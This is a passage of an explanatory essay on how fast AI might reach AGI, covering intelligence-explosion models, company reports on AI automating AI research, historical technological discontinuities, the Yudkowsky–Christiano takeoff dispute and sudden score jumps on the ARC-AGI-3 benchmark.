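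Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, that factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. With r = 0.7, it is 1.23, so each takes about 23% more. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the 5th doubling | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| Length of the 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 6.5 years |
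| Time taken by the first five | 3.9 years | 7.9 years |
| Time taken by the first ten | 5.8 years | 30 years |

In the r = 1.2 column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. This result is sensitive to β as well as r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 15 years.

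Even when r is below 1 and progress eventually fizzles, it can be fast enough for a few years that people living through it would probably call it an explosion. Suppose AI suddenly makes research effort ten times as large, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1. Algorithms at first improve five times as fast as before. By the time the pace has fallen back to its old rate, efficiency has risen more than 200-fold. This would take a little under four years if efficiency had been doubling every year before the jump.

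The early stages of a true explosion could also look ordinary. At r = 1.2, the second doubling takes about 10.4 months instead of 12, a difference too small to show up reliably in the index. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different threshold, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification.

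### Short of infinity

Nothing physical becomes infinitely efficient, so the formula must break down somewhere. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the generation time, meaning the time each round of the feedback loop takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. In each round, companies have to test an idea, train a model and put it to work before the model can contribute to further research.

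In the r = 1.2 example, each doubling from the 19th onwards takes less than a month. If a trip round the loop takes at least a month, the formula must fail by about then. Algorithms would already be more than 250,000 times as efficient as at the start, so a minimum time per loop rules out infinite efficiency but may not rule out an upheaval.

Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months, and successive generations improve on the one before by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After two years the total gain is 1,024-fold, and the factors keep growing, but the total is finite on every date. The Princeton CITP post overlooks this possibility when it rules out an infinite growth rate and then assumes ordinary exponential growth.

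Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which progress accelerates without any increase in outside inputs such as people and chips. The weaker condition is enough for a hockey-stick path.

### Estimating the return to research

Researchers can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

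Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples each year too. These rates give r = 1, exactly on the boundary. They call the calibration very rough, and other published estimates of algorithmic progress would change r substantially.

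| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r if research effort triples |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (training on text, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (training on text, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI) | 2.1 |

Earlier work doesn't narrow the range much. Epoch AI and Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have studied the history of software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that progress would not accelerate with a constant human workforce alone, so any explosion would have to come from AI joining the workforce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, interpret the Epoch AI study as suggesting that r could be above 1, based on imperfect evidence that varies from field to field.

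All these estimates use human effort to predict what AI effort would do. They also assume that better algorithms help at any scale. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that most algorithmic gains so far have been larger for big training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would then accumulate algorithms it couldn't use. The pattern might also reflect incentives, since companies that expect more chips every year have little reason to look for algorithms that work without them.

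### Tasks that AI can't yet do

AI will probably take over research gradually, and the tasks left to people may set the pace. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of this brake:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets.

| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
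|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Anthropic says it has already run into this. Its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

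The formula assumes that the list of human tasks stays fixed, but better models keep shortening it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each advance in technology as both making AI research cheaper and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. When that share falls from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the maximum speedup from AI rises from five times to ten and then to 20. Human tasks will therefore keep limiting the speedup only if some of them stay hard to automate for a long time.

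Research judgement, which includes choosing problems to work on and deciding which results matter, is an obvious candidate for the last task left to people, but it may not be. Anthropic's researchers compared people with Claude at making AI research decisions, and report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This is a company's test of its own product, and winning a comparison on single decisions is easier than steering a project for a year.

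### Experiments and chips

The other brake, a limited supply of chips for experiments, would remain even if AI could do every task. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes. Researchers who are short of chips can design more careful experiments or learn more from small ones, and research effort can grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and more labour eventually adds almost nothing. The condition for an explosion changes accordingly:

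| Compute and labour | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | r × labour's share of research effort above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

The middle row's condition is already hard to meet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If labour's share of research effort is also a third, r has to exceed 3, which is well above every figure in the earlier table. The bottom row's condition is close to impossible to meet, because if it held, an explosion could happen with a constant human workforce and no AI researchers.

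To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, compute can probably substitute for labour. Under this interpretation, σ is 2.58, so an explosion without additional chips looks plausible.

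Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Frontier models had grown so much that an experiment near their size had become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation was cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without large experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

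So the same 27 observations support both views. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training each year. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they concede could make the second estimate badly wrong. Adding the size of frontier models to the calculation changed the result, which should not have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

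Research practice suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two. Researchers rarely test every idea at full size, because scaling laws help them predict large results from small experiments. If AI systems became better than people at making these predictions, compute would limit progress less as AI improved. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some ideas work only at large scale, and nobody can discover those on small models.

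Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. Companies could save money by using AI agents as the extra labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### What the companies report

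Most evidence on AI's part in AI research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. It concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

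Anthropic's most detailed figures come from its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, with more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

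That is a very fast rise, but the index measures who does the work, not how much sooner it is finished. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes the 26% of work at AL4 ten times as fast and the 64% at AL3 twice as fast, and doesn't affect the rest. By Amdahl's law, research overall would run about 2.2 times as fast. If AI made the AL3 work only 25% faster, research would run about 1.6 times as fast.

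The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

That month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year.

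Those figures measure activity, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, although counting text exaggerates the difference because plans are shorter than code. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown greatly. The company calls compute a "gating factor" and doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as these figures.

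The amount of finished code is a little closer to research output. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone let a researcher get more than twice as much done. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when writing one takes almost no effort. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

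Surveys give figures in the same range. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times with Claude Mythos Preview. But people are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also faulted the company for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation, so its criticism doesn't imply that AI helps less than Anthropic thinks.

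Agents do well on tests that use published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. Reproducing a result is a much narrower task than finding one, because somebody has already chosen the question and shown that it has an answer. Agents still need a good deal of human steering on the live projects of OpenAI's researchers. That fits Naam's objection that progress on the company's real internal tasks has been far slower than one would expect from METR's chart.

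### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into one test. In the feedback loop, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms raise capability, and higher capability adds to research effort. They multiply the strengths of these three links to get the strength of the whole loop, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

They put the first link, the return to research, at 1. For the second, they find that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the third, those 4.5 points must therefore roughly double research effort, which works out to about 15% more per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

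The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% a point and the loop's strength is a little under 0.6. They would have had to become about 12 times as productive to pass the test. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger.

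The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and productivity at human tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole, which also needs compute. Both errors make the loop look stronger than it is. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points, which matter most here, may well have added more than the early ones, when models could do little useful research.

The return to research is a larger uncertainty. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the third link needs only 7% a point, so the estimated 9% is enough. But at 4.5 points per doubling, a tenfold gain from algorithms would by itself add 15 points a year to the index, and a fivefold increase in training compute would add another ten. The index has risen by only 14 to 16 points a year, so the tenfold figure is hard to accept unless training compute has barely grown lately, which outsiders can't check.

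We also can't infer how much AI is helping from the straight line on the index, because the line could look almost as straight if AI made researchers two to four times as productive. Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive, labour accounts for a third of research effort, and compute and labour are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. Research effort then rises by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of four. If algorithms also improve 1.6 times as fast but supply only 40% of the growth in effective compute, the index gains about 17 points a year instead of 14. If researchers are only twice as productive, it gains about 15.5. The actual rate since GPT-5 is about 16, and the scores are too uncertain to tell these cases apart.

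Company budgets add another loop. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and more chips produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that the research loop and the economic loops can together sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops must supply the other 0.4. No one has measured the economic loops well, because investors pay for much of the expansion in advance, and companies can't build data centres as quickly as they can change code.

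### A spurt, or a narrow explosion

A loop that passes the test today can fail it later. AI is likely to improve some parts of model development much sooner than others. Suppose two stages of training each take half of the compute. If AI cut the compute needed for one stage almost to zero, training would become nearly twice as efficient, but further gains would then depend on the other stage. Some parts also have limited room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at best become twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress rises steeply and then returns to roughly its old trend.

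A lasting acceleration might also stay narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, such as programming and optimisation, and developers can train these against automatic scoring. The equation doesn't require models to get better at running a business or managing a six-month project. Capability in code and mathematics could follow a hockey stick while progress on everything else stayed close to linear. An index made up mostly of computer-marked tests would then rise sharply without AGI coming much closer.

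Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they describe how it could become broad. An AI system built to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. A model with that algorithm could learn tasks it wasn't trained for, including those that computers can't grade.

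## The moonshot path: a sudden leap from a new idea

On the moonshot path, a single discovery produces progress that would otherwise take many years. This differs from the hockey-stick path, where each improvement in AI helps bring about the next.

People use "moonshot" for three events. One is an insight that makes a new kind of system work. Another is a last missing part, such as lasting memory, that completes a system that is already almost general. The third is a government crash programme on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Some writers also include the intelligence explosion, although each of its steps is only a little faster than the one before.

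A crash programme is the least likely of the three to cause a leap in AI, because private companies already spend at that level. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the largest cloud companies now invest that much roughly every two weeks. A government could still gather a country's chips in one place. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an American project on this scale could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, only about two years ahead of the current trend. Its researchers would still need to know what to build.

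### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology to find out how surprising one in AI would be. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures the jumps in years of progress, and gives the example of a record that stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, so the machine is 95 years early.

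AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it equals more. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lies well outside it.

The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Only 14 of them were both large and robust, and ten events caused those 14. Eight of the ten are in the table; the other two are the George Washington Bridge and a second transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1866.

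| Event | Record | Years of earlier progress in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
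| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Few of these leaps came from a new idea alone. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they could, the record jumped because it reflected 16 years of ordinary improvement all at once. AI could make a similar leap if a system improved at everything except one essential ability and then gained it. Someone who tracked both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted the leap, and Grace makes the same point about missiles.

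A leap on one measure can also be worth little in practice. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years.

Several famous inventions caused no such jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which itself covered a very short period. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

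AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely more than all previous progress. Every such measure makes this jump once, so counting these jumps would make discontinuities common and uninteresting.

### How rare is a leap?

About a third of the trends, 12 of 38, contained a large and robust jump. That share is an upper limit at best, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and AI Impacts (2019) describes the cases as heavily skewed towards discontinuities. A separate survey of 50 technologies, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 with discontinuities that looked big. Its guess is that four of these, or 8% of the total, would survive closer study, and that even this is probably too high.

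The yearly rate is far lower, at about one large robust jump per trend per thousand years. Such jumps produced 14% of all the progress in these trends, which is a more useful figure for AGI. If the AGI threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere along the way, the chance that such a jump will carry AI across it is at most about 14%.

Measuring jumps in years of progress sets a very high bar in a field that moves as fast as AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so even a ten-year jump would have to add 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A jump of 30 points would be only about two years of progress, but it would shock everyone in the field and might be enough for AGI. The historical base rate is very little help in estimating the likelihood of a leap that size.

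Grace also found that a jump is often the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the leap of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, progress on the moonshot path would jump and then continue at a faster rate than before.

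### Reasons to expect a leap near AGI

The base rate covers all technologies, and AGI might differ from the rest. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews 11 arguments that it does and finds none convincing, but leaves the question open.

Two of the arguments come from evolution. Humans are much more successful than other apes after a fairly short period of separate evolution, and their brains are bigger but otherwise similar. A small increase in brain size seems to have greatly increased ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so our ancestors could have been far from the best scientists possible with brains of their size. But AI developers aim for these skills, and would probably build the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. Much of humanity's success may also come from language and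 sharing inventions, rather than from individual intelligence.

Another argument for a sudden leap is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, which researchers could find in one step. The reply is that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused sudden jumps in progress, so to cause one, intelligence would have to be unusually simple even among simple inventions.

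Being able to copy software easily can amplify a leap that has already happened, but it's hard to see how it could start one. Some people expect a leap because finding a design for AGI probably takes more computing than training one system, and training takes more than running it, so the discoverer could run a vast number of copies straight away. But a new audio player is just as easy to copy, and it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

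A better argument for a sudden leap is that a small improvement can cross an important threshold. A slightly better boat may suddenly reach the next island, and a system slightly better than a person may suddenly take the person's job. A machine that replaces a worker must also be good enough at every part of the job, so by then it will be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill and use machines for part of a job long before the machines can do all of it. Companies also invest more when a big reward seems close, so the cost of crossing a threshold should rise enough to offset much of the gain. Nuclear weapons partly support this, since they were a huge leap in energy per kilogram but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. The transatlantic flight shows that thresholds can still produce leaps in performance, even if the buyer pays a fair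 price for them.

AGI could also "start high" on something nobody has measured before. AI Impacts thinks anything important would show up in a broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group had not properly investigated the last example, AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered several board games. It replies to the argument for an intelligence explosion that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate.

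Many of these replies depend on the claim that large jumps are extremely rare. The group had verified only about five when it wrote the replies. By 2020, Grace had concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. This weakens the replies, but not enough to make the arguments they answer convincing.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The best-known dispute over whether progress will be sudden or gradual is between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so in his view the economy would be unrecognisable before the most explosive phase began.

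He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. If the better system could transform the world, the slightly worse one could transform much of it, and many well-funded companies would be trying to build it. A leap would require a large gain that all those companies had overlooked.

Yudkowsky thinks such gains exist. He argues that the precursors of a powerful technology are often nearly useless, just as a pile of uranium below the critical mass gives off a little heat and one above it can destroy a city. Regulation and slow adoption could also keep early AI systems from changing the economy much, so output might look normal until very late. He treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that general intelligence has a threshold like uranium's critical mass. Christiano replies, much as AI Impacts does, that evolution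 wasn't trying to produce scientists.

The two struggled to agree on a test because both theories predict roughly the same events until near the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of performing at gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

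Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence for his theory. The outcome was about twice as likely under his theory as under Christiano's, so someone who began with even odds should end at about two to one in Yudkowsky's favor. Progress was also fairly gradual, though much faster than Christiano had expected. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, and in 2025 both companies' models scored 35.

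The economic record so far fits Christiano's view better. By 2025, AI companies were earning billions of dollars a year from systems that few people would call general, so if these systems are precursors of AGI, the precursors are already useful. But this evidence covers only language models, and the strongest recent case for a leap concerns a different kind of system.

### An algorithm like the brain's

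Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made that case in his 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*. He expects AGI to come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, similar to the one he thinks the human brain uses.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which has enabled people to build nuclear reactors and go to the Moon although it did not evolve for either. He argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, whether it handles vision, language or planning. If so, the genome can describe a method that learns almost anything from a single lifetime's experience. He doubts that language models use this method or that developers can reach it by making the models bigger.

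Byrnes also gives a reason why the precursors would look useless. Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human writing, so even a weak one can produce a passable letter. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and it would look like a toy until it could. By then it would already have most of what superintelligence needs. He guesses that the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. He also expects the training to need very little computing power compared with today's models.

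Byrnes points out that few people in 2018 saw language models as a route to AGI, in response to the objection that somebody would probably have found such an algorithm by now if it existed.

The human brain proves that some physical system can learn this way, but the method may not be simple enough for a small team to discover. Evolution may have tuned many separate parts over hundreds of millions of years. If Byrnes is right, little will happen until shortly before the leap. The same would be true if the algorithm didn't exist or were very complicated, so years without visible progress aren't evidence for or against his view. Continued progress by language models does count against it, because they might reach AGI before anyone finds his algorithm.

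### Bets on other methods

Several prominent researchers are betting money and careers on another method. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found the company Advanced Machine Intelligence. He argues that predicting text teaches a model too little about the physical world. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, learns to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf moves in a video of a tree.

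V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there, is the best-known test of this approach. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could then plan movements for arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot training but still far from general intelligence.

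David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is trying to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. All three games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so its success doesn't show that the approach would work where neither exists.

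Some of the most surprising results have come from very small networks. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which improves its answer by passing it through the same small network repeatedly. With only seven million adjustable numbers, it scored 8% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and about 45% on their predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, outscoring many language models that were more than ten thousand times larger. However, it had to be trained on puzzles of the same type and could do nothing else. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

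These projects have shown that other methods can match or beat language models on a narrow task with far less data or computing. None has publicly matched language models across a wide range of cognitive work, but Byrnes would expect even the right method to fall short of that until quite late in its development.

### Where past gains came from

The history of algorithms gives some idea of what a new method might add. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) uses experiments to challenge the usual view that many small improvements produced most of the gains.

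The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they trained small language models and removed the main innovations one at a time. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they took from other studies explained less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold, which left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

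They found most of the gain by varying the size of the models. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, the transformer's advantage grew with training compute. Including this effect raised the total gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. When they extended the calculation to the largest models of 2025, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 91% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain because the experiments were small and the extrapolation was long.

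Suppose a new idea halves the compute needed for a training run of 10¹⁸ operations, and the efficiency gain grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.3. At 10²⁴ operations, the idea would make training about 126 times as efficient. A researcher who tried it on a small model would find it useful, but the rest of the gain would appear only as companies built larger models.

The transformer followed roughly this pattern. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, but developers needed years of growth in compute to get the full benefit, so the progress from one of the field's most important ideas looked more gradual than sudden.

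The next idea could produce gains faster, because the data centres already exist. In the example, a company that went straight to a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of Grok 4's, would gain about 800-fold. Effective compute now grows roughly fifteenfold a year, so that would be two and a half years of progress in one step. It would feel like a leap but fall well below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

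Gundlach's results are a problem for Byrnes because they suggest that big algorithmic gains need big computers. But the results cover only systems that learn from text, and Byrnes expects the next method to be different. The brain also shows that intelligence can run on about 20 watts.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% on unfamiliar games

The most sudden recent improvement that could test these ideas came on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes a collection of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions, then use what it has learned on harder levels.

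The score depends on efficiency. If h is the number of actions a typical successful human tester took on a level and a is the number the AI took, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

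The foundation's testers could solve every game, but the best frontier model at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and, 15 days later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the newer model with strong logical reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of basic conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a "noticeable step-function change".

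Astra's jump is hard to call a discontinuity under AI Impacts' rule, which requires ten years of progress at the previous rate. From the March release to 24 July, the record rose by about 7.4 points a month. Astra then added 32.5 points in under six weeks, when the earlier rate would have added about ten, so it was roughly three months early. Opus 5 was about ten months ahead of the slower trend up to GPT-5.6.

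The calculation is meaningless if it starts in the spring. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 0.4%, so the record had not risen, and dividing any gain by a rate of zero gives infinity. AI Impacts therefore sets such cases aside and looks for a broader measure with a longer history. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra scored about 4.5 points above June's record-holder, Claude Fable 5. That put Astra about one month ahead of the trend, well within the error of the scores.

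The scoring also makes steady progress look sudden. If each new model could finish one more level of a five-level game at human efficiency, the scores would be 7%, 20%, 40%, 67% and 100%, with a bigger gain each time. The change in testing conditions may also have helped later models. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation rewrote its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward, and didn't retest the six models it had already scored.

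Even so, an ability that frontier models almost entirely lacked in March was common among the best of them by autumn. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Some people thought the low scores showed that language models needed a new idea, and if Astra contains one, OpenAI hasn't revealed it. The result suggests that a near-zero score is poor evidence that a new idea is needed.

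### What the 99.9% adds

Astra scored 99.9% on the same private games when ARC Prize tested it with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the history when it gets too long.

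Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had seen a smaller version of this effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the public games after the company turned on the same two features (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

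| Model and games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The private games are harder, so the difference between the models is larger than it looks. The better model and the better memory both mattered, but many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the private games in the standard harness, and so credited the model alone with the effect of both.

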